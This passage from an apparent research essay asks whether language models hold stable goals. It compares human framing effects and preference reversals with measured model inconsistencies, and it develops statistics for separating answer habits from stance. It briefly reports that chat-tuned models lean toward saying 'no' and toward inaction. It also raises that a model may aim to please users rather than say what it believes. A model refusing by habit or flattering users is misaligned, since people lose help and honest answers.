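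Applicant A got higher salary offers than B when people saw only one of them, but lower offers when people saw both. Differences in information were enough to produce this apparent preference reversal. People had no way to know whether 10 programs in YT was a lot, and when the experimenters asked what was typical, their estimates followed the applicants they had seen. The experimenters then gave these estimates to new participants, who each judged a single applicant, and their salary offers showed the same reversal.

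Sensible inference can even lead people in a circle. Another experiment offered three sound systems with made-up features:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound Depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic Power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Someone who sees two systems at a time can do little better than pick the one that wins on more features. That means A over B, B over C, and C over A. Randomly varying tastes can also produce an occasional circle, so the experimenters used a stricter standard called the triangle inequality:

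P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Anyone who draws a consistent ranking at random for each question will choose A over C with probability at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1, because every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A third of the participants clearly broke this rule, which means that the pair they were shown affected how they ranked the systems.

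Inference cannot explain every human shift, and McKenzie and colleagues do not say that it does. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, people knew every chance and every payoff, so they learned nothing new about the bet from being asked for a price. Similarly, the last two digits of a social security number give no information about what a bottle of wine is worth. The legal scholar Claire Hill judges the medical example more harshly. She argues in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)* (2008) that it is reasonable to lack a complete and stable ranking of everything, but that a person who prefers a treatment that cures 80% of patients to one that fails to cure 20% has made a mistake. A doctor's choice of words can reveal what the doctor thinks, but wording decided by a coin toss carries no such information.

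Researchers can run the same test on a model. They can check what it infers from the wording, state that information outright in every version of the question, and see whether the shift disappears. But if the model's choice changes when two options are swapped, anyone defending the goal attribution has to explain what information the order could have conveyed.

### Having no preference to report

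People may have no opinion to report on some questions. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers were non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who held no opinion. On several issues, people's answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in a later one. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could explain much of this instability, so the problem might be the survey rather than the public.

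Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, look for non-attitudes among the people who help train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, annotators rate a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. The researchers place such ratings on a scale that runs from non-attitudes, through constructed preferences, to genuine preferences. They first searched a dataset called PRISM for cases where one person had rated near-identical exchanges, and found that 136 of 683 pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these, the prompt, the reply and the model were exactly the same. They sorted the 44 as follows:

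| Category | Cases | Example of one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person |

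The 44 cases were included because their ratings disagreed, and four-fifths of the original pairs differed by less than 15 points, so it would be wrong to conclude that 57% of human ratings are empty. The researchers also sorted cases partly by subject matter, treating a greeting as giving people no basis for a preference. That is reasonable, but it means the table doesn't independently show what the annotators were thinking.

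Their other dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to a framing experiment. People rated how harmful requests were, and some requests meant the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings of such a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. Less consistent people also tended to give lower harm ratings, so the inconsistencies did not cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

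The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more general doubt in 2016. They argued that behavioral economists often treat a person as an inner rational agent with perfectly consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that causes errors. But nobody has shown that this inner agent exists. A cafeteria customer, for example, might take whichever dessert is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect attention and unlimited powers of reasoning, he might still feel drawn to the cake when the cake is at the front and to the fruit when the fruit is. He couldn't work out which feeling was the error by reasoning better. He does want a dessert, though, so the argument counts against a hidden ranking of desserts but not against the broader goal of having one.

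In cases where the skeptics are right, human inconsistency doesn't support attributing goals to a model, because the people in the comparison lack the preference too. A defender of such attributions therefore needs human cases with independent signs of a real goal. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs from earlier survey research. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fit the person's related attitudes, and predict the person's choices.

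### What it takes to have a goal

Psychologists can measure how stable someone's answers are, but we need an account of what a goal is to say whether they are stable enough for the person to have one. Interpretationism, associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, offers a fairly undemanding account. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of situations, and are reasonably easy to work out.

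A person's desire for coffee does well by these standards. It lets us predict that she will head for a café, lose interest after three cups, and probably want more tomorrow. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, by contrast, adds nothing to what gravity already predicts. Desires don't have to explain everything a person does. We explain shivering and slips of the tongue in other ways, and still credit people with goals. Similarly, supposing that the gamblers in Las Vegas wanted to win money explains why they sat down at the table and studied the odds. It doesn't predict that they would put the higher price on the bet they had turned down, so we keep the desire and add a fact about how people set prices.

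Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist could make a similar case for language models. If a model outputs, without evidence, that a certain professor teaches at Harvard, it may be useful to suppose that the model believes this, because we can then predict that it will place her office in Cambridge. A few contradictory answers would not undermine this explanation, but if the model's answers were contradictory on every question, the interpretationist would have to conclude that it had no beliefs.

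We also have less reason to credit a system with goals when another explanation fits its behavior better. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could fool people for a while, but stored rules explain its replies and blunders better. The same reasoning rules out goals for the program that prints "A" whatever the question, since we can predict its every answer without mentioning goals.

Philosophers who find interpretationism too generous also want to look inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), test models for internal states that represent the world and for stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of internal representations. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without ever showing it a board or the rules. The researchers could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal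 activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. However, a system can represent a board without having the goal of winning, and the evidence for dispositions to act is less conclusive. Coding agents make plans, run tests and try again when something fails, which looks a lot like pursuing a goal. But a user supplies the goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last.

Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a small change to a prompt can lead to very different behavior. They sketch two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce all the different answers, and the model may not always say what it believes.

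Either reply might save the claim that models have goals, but neither gives much support to a ranking like the one in *Utility Engineering*. If every conversation has its own agent, a ranking compiled from thousands of conversations resembles an opinion poll, which can produce a ranking that nobody holds. If the model is trying to please the user, its answers about Japanese and American lives reflect what it expects the user to like, and the researchers would have misidentified its goal.

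### Whether next-word prediction allows enough coherence

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the trouble comes from the way models produce answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system then either takes the likeliest word or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Picking the likeliest answer to "which would you prefer?" is a different task from picking the best option, and the two can come apart. Suppose that a model's answers about three actions reflect these probabilities:

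| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

A beats B in the first and third rows, which together give "A" a 60% probability when the model chooses between them. Adding the rows in the same way gives "B" 60% against C and "C" 60% against A. A model that always gives the most likely answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and anyone who charges it a small fee for each swap can use it as a money pump.

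Bets cause similar trouble. In another of Goldstein's examples, A and B are events that cannot both happen, and the model divides its confidence among three views of their chances:

| Confidence in the view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most likely answers are 30% for A and 40% for B when it is asked about each separately. Its most likely answer for "A or B" is also 30%, because two of the three views give that figure. For bets that pay $100, it will therefore pay $30 to bet on A and $40 to bet on B, and accept $30 from someone who wants to bet on "A or B". It must pay that person anything it wins on A or B, so it always loses $40. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. A person with the same doubts could avoid it by averaging the three views, which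 gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for either.

Goldstein allows for some incoherence, since people's preferences may sometimes be circular too. On many theories, however, a creature with desires must be mostly coherent. We can describe a person as pursuing goals, with noise and some specific biases. Goldstein thinks a model doesn't fit this description, because its word probabilities explain both its sensible answers and its circular ones. He also expects the problem to be common, since next-word predictors routinely spread their probability over many answers.

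Goldstein then considers three ways a model might avoid this problem. First, it could stay consistent within a single conversation, where it can see what it has already said. He accepts that this may be enough for an agent that lasts as long as the conversation. Second, it could have coherent beliefs and desires hidden inside it, but he objects that these would still produce incoherent answers and so wouldn't guide action as beliefs and desires should. Third, it could assign extreme probabilities to words, or treat related questions as unrelated. He replies that training pushes against this because it rewards accurate predictions of varied human text.

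That last reply is weaker for a model whose developers have also trained it to earn rewards, since the reward can favor one answer over a realistic spread of answers. The main argument is also limited, because a circle appears only if the model gives substantial probability to rankings that disagree in the right way. A model might do so for a kayak, a mug and a movie ticket while always ranking $5,000 above all three. Goldstein says that the extent of the problem depends on how much the rankings differ, and Mazeika and colleagues found few circles in their largest models.

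It is also unclear whether people would do better in the same position. If the model in the first table samples its answers from its probabilities, the sum in the triangle inequality is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. This is within the limit, so the model passes the test that psychologists use to tell shifting but consistent tastes from truly circular ones. Three separate answers will still be circular 28% of the time, but the same is true of a person whose tastes vary to the same degree. The model fails only if it always gives its most likely answer, which raises the sum to 2.

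The contrast between human biases and word probabilities is also less sharp than it looks. A complete account of the brain would explain people's good and bad decisions alike, but we would still talk about their desires. Lederman and Mahowald make the same point about models. A model does follow its word probabilities, but knowing this doesn't let us predict any of its answers until someone has calculated those probabilities. If supposing that the model wants something makes its answers easier to predict, an interpretationist can accept both explanations.

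### Five checks for a fair comparison

Goldstein suggests measuring how often models behave incoherently, and says that a model that matches the human rate might fit our ordinary idea of a creature with beliefs and desires. This check is useful, and the other accounts support four more.

1. Compare the size of the shifts. Researchers should change the same questions in the same ways for people and for the model, and count how often each reverses. Goldstein's argument makes this matter because desires may require a minimum of coherence, and interpretationists care because every unexplained reversal is a failed prediction. Anyone who follows Plott will want the human figures to come from people who have had some practice.

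2. Separate answering habits from preferences. A response bias is a pull toward a position, label or word that does not depend on what the option says. Researchers should cancel such biases out and see what remains, which we can call the model's stance. Interpretationism makes this check important because a habit of answering "A" is a rival explanation of the same choices. It also helps to identify non-attitudes, which may leave no stance behind.

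3. Change something that ought to matter. If the model has stable values from which it constructs its answers, more of a good thing should make an option more attractive under every wording. McKenzie and colleagues' account adds that a change in wording should affect the choice only as far as it affects what the model believes about the options.

4. Repeat the question in other settings. Converse's work makes persistence over time a mark of a real attitude. For models, researchers also need to vary the deployment context, the task within which the model makes its choice, such as writing a news article or a forum post. Goldstein and Levinstein's two replies make different predictions here. Separate agents could want different things in each conversation, while a single underlying goal should show up in all of them.

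5. See whether the preference affects what the model does. Interpretationists expect a real desire to predict behavior well beyond the questionnaire that revealed it. Philosophers who require internal representations also want to know whether the state that represents the outcome helps to cause the behavior.

A model can do well on one of these checks for reasons unrelated to goals. A program that always chose the option with more letters would make the same choice when the order of the options was swapped, which is more consistent than most people are. But it would choose "a thousand paper cuts" over "ten dollars" because the phrase has more letters.

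## Comparing the size of the shifts in people and models

Comparing the size of the shifts in people and models fairly takes some care, because models aren't tested in experiments the same way people are.

### Which human figure matches which model figure

A person who answers two versions of a question in one sitting can remember the first answer and repeat it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students could try this, although they had a dozen bets to remember and an hour's gap between versions. A model that gets each question in a fresh conversation can't remember its first answer, so people may look more consistent than models simply because they remember. Researchers can spread the human answers over several days or put both versions to the model in one conversation, although the model may then just copy its earlier answer.

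Repeated answers from one model have no exact human equivalent. Twenty fresh answers aren't like a sample of twenty people, because people differ from one another in lasting ways. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight models on 119 positions and finds that a model disagrees with itself 13% of the time on average, and with the other models 22% of the time. Self-disagreement ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Twenty fresh answers also aren't much like one person answering twenty times, since the person would remember, get bored and perhaps start to think harder.

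The best we can do is to pair up the figures that address the same question:

| Question | Human figure | Model figure |
|---|---|---|
| How much do answers vary when nothing changes? | One person answers the same question twice | One model answers the same prompt in two conversations |
| How far does a new wording push one respondent? | One person answers each version many times | One model's share of answers under each version |
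| How far does it push a population? | Separate groups each answer one version | Shares pooled across many models |
| Can a respondent keep its answers in line? | One person answers both versions in one session | One model answers both versions in one conversation |

Most human framing studies belong in the third row and most model studies in the second. A gap of 30 points between two groups of people could mean that 30% of them always follow the wording and 70% never do. A model with the same gap is a single respondent whose probability of choosing an option changes with the wording. We can compare the two gaps as measures of how strongly wording affects choices, but only the model's gap describes an individual.

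Counting disagreements can also make a shift look larger than it is. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a mug in 65% of its answers when the kayak comes first and in 35% when it comes second. Two answers, one from each order, disagree 54.5% of the time (0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35). But two answers to the same version already disagree 45.5% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35), so changing the order adds only 9 points. If p and q are the shares under the two versions, the added disagreement is always (p − q)², here 0.3² = 0.09.

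*Robots in the City* (2026) reports both rates needed for this calculation. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-26B, chose between images that contained a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. When the researchers repeated a trial unchanged, the models picked the same image again 81% and 82% of the time. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two images, the figures were 74% and 75%. For the model at 74%, 19 of the 26 points of disagreement occur even without the swap, so the 74% alone would overstate the swap's effect. The remaining 7 points are still not trivial, because by the formula above they correspond to a typical shift of about 26 points in the share of answers that favor a given image.

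The results also differ widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. Between the delivery robot and the humanoid, Qwen chose the same image 93% of the time whether or not the images had traded sides. Between the delivery robot and no robot, its agreement fell from 65% to 52% when the images traded sides, barely better than chance. People are also least consistent when they find two options almost equally good, so a fair comparison has to use choices that are equally close for people and the model.

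### Choosing one bet and pricing another

The 2026 preference-reversal experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview is the closest match between a model design and a human one. The experimenter used 28 pairs of bets in the style of Lichtenstein and Slovic, plus eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better. For each pair, a model chose between the bets ten times and named a selling price for each bet ten times, always in a fresh conversation. The experimenter repeated this in three prompt formats and at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

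The experimenter needed a measure that works for answers from separate conversations. Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and v the probability that the safer bet gets the higher price, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is the chance that a random choice and a random pair of prices point to different bets:

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, then under random pairing it chooses the safer bet but prices the other higher in 0.80 × 0.65 = 52% of pairs. It does the reverse in 0.20 × 0.35 = 7%, so the inconsistency rate is 59%. Some of this could come from how we happened to pair choices with prices. We can minimize the inconsistency by matching every set of prices that favors the safer bet with a choice of that bet. This makes 35 of the 80 points consistent, but the other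 45 still conflict with the prices. Random pairing therefore can't explain at least 45 points of the inconsistency, which is the gap between the two rates, |c − v|.

A model that tossed a coin for every answer would have c = v = 0.5, an inconsistency rate of 50%, and a floor of zero. We therefore learn very little from a rate near 50% until we know the floor, or at least which kind of reversal is more common.

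In the main format, the four models averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment provides a human column:

| | 173 students | Models, lowest reasoning | Models, highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 42.5% | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | 3.1% | 9.5% | 5.3% |
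| All reversals | 45.6% | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Difference between the two kinds | 39.4 points | 29.4 points | 20.1 points |

The last row gives the fairest comparison. Subtracting one kind of reversal from the other leaves c − v, which is the same however we pair choices with prices. It therefore doesn't matter that each student gave both answers and could remember the first, while the models' answers came from separate conversations. The experimenter also reported average floors of 34.2 and 27.1 points, but with only ten answers per question, chance inflates a floor. Even a model that answered by coin toss would show a floor of around 15 points, because its two shares would rarely be exactly equal. In the last row, such errors mostly cancel out over many pairs of bets.

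By this measure, the models shifted in the human direction, but somewhat less than the students did. However, the students' pairs of bets had nearly equal expected values, while in some of the models' pairs one bet had a modestly higher expected value, which should make it easier to answer consistently. A larger share of the models' reversals were also in the unusual direction, as we would expect if their answers contained more random error.

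All four models became more consistent at the highest reasoning setting, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. We can't say that reasoning caused this, because a provider's setting changes several things at once. Visible answers also became roughly ten times longer on average, although Gemini improved without writing more. Like people, the models were rarely inconsistent about pairs in which one bet was plainly better. Nobody yet knows whether these models would reverse themselves within a single conversation. The experimenter proposes to test this next.

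### Typing errors, labels and scales

Models looked much less human in earlier work. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) rewrote questions from American opinion surveys. Some of their changes are known to sway people, such as reversing the order of the answers, removing the middle of a scale or inviting the respondent to agree. Others were misspellings that people ignore. Nine models answered each version 50 times. No model's answers shifted as people's do on all five of the changes that sway people, and every model's answers shifted significantly in response to some of the misspellings.

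Training for chat seemed to make the models' reactions less like people's. The chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 models reacted less than the untuned versions to the changes that sway people and more to the misspellings, whose effects were 81% larger on average. People who feel sure of an opinion are harder to sway, but in seven of the nine models, Tjuatja and colleagues found no link between how evenly a model's answers were spread, a measure of uncertainty, and how far they moved.

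No people answered these questions, though. The researchers compared the models' shifts with the direction of human effects in older surveys, so they couldn't say whose shifts were larger. Some of the misspellings were also severe, such as "pvarite citziens sluhod" for "private citizens should". Models process text in chunks of letters, and scrambling a word breaks it into unfamiliar chunks. If a model answers differently because it misread the question, the change is evidence of a weakness in reading and is little evidence of the model's attitudes.

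*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) filled part of the gap by giving people and models the same instructions. Five open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, labeled texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion, answering 100 times for each text and wording. Human annotators did a subset of the offensiveness and emotion tasks, with ten wordings of each task and a group of ten people labeling each text under each wording. Each annotator saw only one wording per task, so the human comparison is between groups.

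The researchers measured shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. People's answers shifted more on average (0.32) than models' answers (0.22), but much of that difference probably comes from the sample sizes. If the true share choosing a label is 50%, the share in a group of ten people is typically off by 16 percentage points, and the share in 100 model answers by 5. The human groups also consisted of different people, while each model was compared with itself.

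For this reason Li and colleagues put more weight on how much the divergence varied from one wording to another. Its standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, which suggests that certain wordings shifted the models sharply, while people stayed about as far apart as any two small groups would. This comparison is also biased, because the researchers had chosen six of the wordings because they moved the models the most, a moderate amount or the least. That choice would widen the models' spread even if people were equally sensitive overall.

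Separate significance tests on the human answers give a more detailed picture. Each row below compares a new wording with the original instructions:

| Change | Human offensiveness ratings | Human emotion labels |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels or a different scale | Shifted, in both versions tested | Shifted |
| Labels in reverse or random order | Shifted (reversed) | No significant shift (shuffled) |
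| Misspelled labels | No significant shift | Shifted |
| Labels in capitals | No significant shift | No significant shift |
| Request for a confidence score | Shifted | No significant shift |
| Request to answer carefully | No significant shift | Shifted |

Human answers shifted significantly in eight of the 18 tests, where chance alone would produce about one. The tests may overstate the effect, since they treat all answers as independent although each person labeled 20 texts. A few harsh raters in one group could therefore look like an effect of the wording. Still, people do not ignore label order or misspellings. Li and colleagues conclude that these changes affect people less than they affect models, and that new labels shift both. Some of the shift from new labels is unavoidable, because a seven-point scale has no exact equivalents for five verbal labels. By contrast, the request to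 answer carefully affected people much more than it affected models.

These results concern small and medium-sized models, and the largest of the five was the most stable. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, eight more recent models gave nearly the same average scores after the researchers paraphrased all 18 items of a questionnaire about general beliefs. The new averages correlated at 0.99 with the originals and differed by 0.15 scale points. Averages over several items can hide shifts on individual ones, but a model whose answers changed erratically with every rewording couldn't produce this result.

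Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas depended heavily on other surface details, even ones as small as whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

### Doing nothing and saying no

The clearest evidence of shifts beyond the human range comes from moral dilemmas. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same cases to people and to models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. A representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. Another 474 people answered dilemmas reworded to test for consistency, and another 491 judged everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether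 they have behaved badly.

People have an omission bias, meaning they judge harm from action more severely than equal harm from inaction. The models had a stronger version of the same bias. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports results for questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate that helps many people. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

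A shift of nearly 50 points is very large when people show almost none. But the change in the question may have been relevant. Many moral philosophers think there is a real difference between causing harm and allowing it, and a respondent that cared a great deal about not interfering would produce this pattern because of its values. A defender of goal attributions could therefore count the shift as evidence about what the model wants, but would then have to show that the model avoids interfering elsewhere too.

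That defense doesn't work for the other bias. Most of the models leaned toward answering "no", even when the researchers reversed the question so that "no" meant the opposite decision. In the Reddit cases, according to 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. A model would show a 30-point gap, for example, if it approved of an action in 35% of its answers when approval required a "yes" and in 65% when approval required a "no". Its view of the action wouldn't explain that difference, since only the wording of the question changed.

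Surveys have long found that people lean the opposite way, tending to agree with whatever statement they are given, so the models' lean isn't an exaggeration of the usual human habit. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as an exception to the models' lean in the reworded dilemmas.

The comparison unfairly favors the critics because the human figure is an average over hundreds of people, whose leans toward "yes" and "no" can cancel out, while each model is a single respondent. A few of the 491 people may well have a lean of 30 points, and we would still say that they have goals. To settle this, researchers would have to ask each person many reversed pairs and report how the individual leans are distributed.

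Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the version Meta had tuned for use as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the untuned version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. This suggests that chatbot training caused the biases, at least in this family of models. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, attributes them to developers' efforts to make the model behave as they and their users thought a good chatbot should.

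This finding is a problem for both critics and defenders of goal attributions. Critics can no longer attribute inconsistency simply to next-word prediction, because the version trained only to predict text did not have these biases. Defenders usually say a model acquires its values during chatbot training, but here that training produced a bias toward a word. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, later traced this bias to the form of the question rather than to any change in moral judgment.

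### One dilemma in two wordings, put to 82 models

The largest framing shift appears in a voting game. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine that they were living people voting for option A or option B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies unless B wins a majority. One wording states that choosing A guarantees survival. The other states that everyone survives if most people choose B, and leaves the reader to infer that A is safe.

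Each model answered each wording 20 times. Across all models, the share choosing B rose from 4.3% under the first wording to 68.8% under the second. The shift varied a great deal by family:

| Family | Models | Chose B, first wording | Chose B, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% |
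| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% |

Whenever Claude's models gave a valid answer, they chose A under the first wording and B under the second. The figures for Claude understate this reversal because the models failed to give a valid answer in more than a quarter of the trials.

Since this result pools many models, the natural comparison is with a gap between groups of people. In the disease problem, that gap was 50 points in the original experiment and roughly 29 in the large replication, compared with 64.5 for the models. But Wang and Zhang didn't give their game to any people, so we don't know how many people its wording would sway. The researchers also set the models' randomness very low, which makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time. A model that moves from slightly favoring A to slightly favoring B will then appear to have reversed completely.

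The change of wording may have been relevant to the choice. The two versions are logically equivalent except in an exact tie, but the right vote depends partly on how others will vote. If everyone reads a text that stresses how B could save them all, more of them will probably vote for B, which makes B a safer choice. McKenzie and colleagues found this sort of inference behind some human framing effects. A researcher could check for it in the models by asking them to predict how many votes B would get.

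The shift was much smaller in models that reasoned before answering. Their share of B answers rose from 0.3% to 25.4%, or about 25 points, compared with 76 points for the other models. The two sets contained different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference. A shift of 25 points is still within the range that psychologists find in people.

The researchers do have a human benchmark for another game. According to PsyPost, they took a task in which people pay to uncover hidden prizes before picking a basket, and turned it into text for fourteen models, from GPT-3.5 to members of the GPT-5 family. Misleading nudges swayed the models far more than they swayed people. But a nudge is partly advice, and developers train chatbots to take prompts seriously, so excessive trust in the prompt could produce this result without any change in the model's goal.

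### How steady the newest models are on easy questions

Some of what looks like a shifting preference may be ordinary unreliability, which researchers can measure with questions that have a right answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all four questions in a family.

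This drop doesn't show that wording misleads the models. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Faisal (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that some variants change the objects or the layout, not just the wording. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one model had already failed. Problems with seeing images, which have little to do with a model's goals, caused 73% of the wrong answers.

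The exam is still useful as a baseline. The most reliable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% on the stricter score. For the weakest, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time was as wide as 80 points. If a weak model changes its answer to a question about preferences, the change may reflect general unreliability, and a critic should rule this out before attributing it to the lack of a goal. The same change is harder to attribute to unreliability in a model that is otherwise very steady.

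### Where the parity argument holds

| Change to the question | Shift in people | Shift in models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing bets instead of choosing between them | 39 points | 29 points, or 20 with more reasoning | Human size and direction |
| New labels or a new scale | Significant | Significant | Similar in kind, size uncertain |
| Misspellings and reversed labels | Sometimes significant | Often larger | Larger in the smaller models tested |
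| Making the altruistic option a matter of doing nothing | Close to zero | Nearly 50 points | Much larger, but perhaps a real value |
| Reversing the question so that "no" means the opposite | 4.6 points on average | 10 to 34 points | No counterpart in the average person |

The table leaves out the voting game because no people have played it, so we can't yet say that its 64.5-point shift is larger than the human shift.

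On this evidence, the parity argument is fair when a model chooses one bet but puts a higher price on another, but not when it leans toward "no", because the average person has no such lean. The model could still have a goal. If a man said "no" to nearly everything, we wouldn't conclude that he wanted nothing. We would ask him each question both ways round and look for answers that his habit doesn't explain.

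## Separating answering habits from the preference beneath them

To find the preferences that a model's answering habits may hide, researchers ask each question in two versions, so that a habit helps an option in one version and hurts it in the other. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, calls the two versions a flip pair. Suppose we want to know whether a model prefers a kayak to a mug. Let p₊ be how often it picks the kayak when the kayak comes first, and p₋ how often it does so when the kayak comes second. Then

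z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Both numbers run from −1 to 1. The first, z, estimates the model's stance. A pull toward the first position raises p₊ and lowers p₋, so its effects tend to cancel out when we add the two shares. The second, b, measures the bias. A liking for kayaks raises both shares, so it tends to cancel out when we subtract. The invented tallies for the kayak, the mug and $5,000 give these results:

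| Pair | p₊ | p₋ | Stance z | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 against mug | 100% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| $5,000 against kayak | 100% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Kayak against mug | 90% | 30% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This model clearly prefers the money to the mug, whatever its answering habits. The kayak's lead over the mug is much smaller than the effect of position. A single fixed habit could produce all three rows, even though the habit may look twice as strong in the last row as in the first.

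### Why a habit shows mainly in close choices

Huang describes the two shares with one formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here σ is the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. θ is the strength of the model's preference, on a scale from −1 to 1. The habit adds m to θ in one version of the question and subtracts m in the other. s sets how gradually the model's choices switch as θ passes zero, so a decisive model has a small s.

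Suppose a model has m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. If it slightly prefers the kayak, with θ = 0.1, the fractions are 0.3/0.1 = 3 and −0.1/0.1 = −1, so it picks the kayak 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other. If θ is 0.6, the fractions are 8 and 4, and it picks the kayak about 100% and 98% of the time.

| Preference θ | p₊ | p₋ | Stance z | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0 | 0.76 |
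| 0.1 | 95% | 27% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 73% | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The habit is equally strong in every row, but it changes many answers when the options are nearly tied and almost none when the preference is strong. The same model will therefore show a large bias if a critic tests it on close calls and hardly any if a defender tests it on easy choices.

Other experiments are consistent with this. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. Moving an investment within the list could change how much a model seemed to value it. But the models' rankings stayed fairly stable, with instability appearing only when two investments were almost equally attractive. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models acting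 as judges favored the last answer on questions about what people prefer, but were much less affected by position on factual questions. This is probably because one answer to a factual question is usually much stronger than the others.

### Indifference or a habit that overrides a preference

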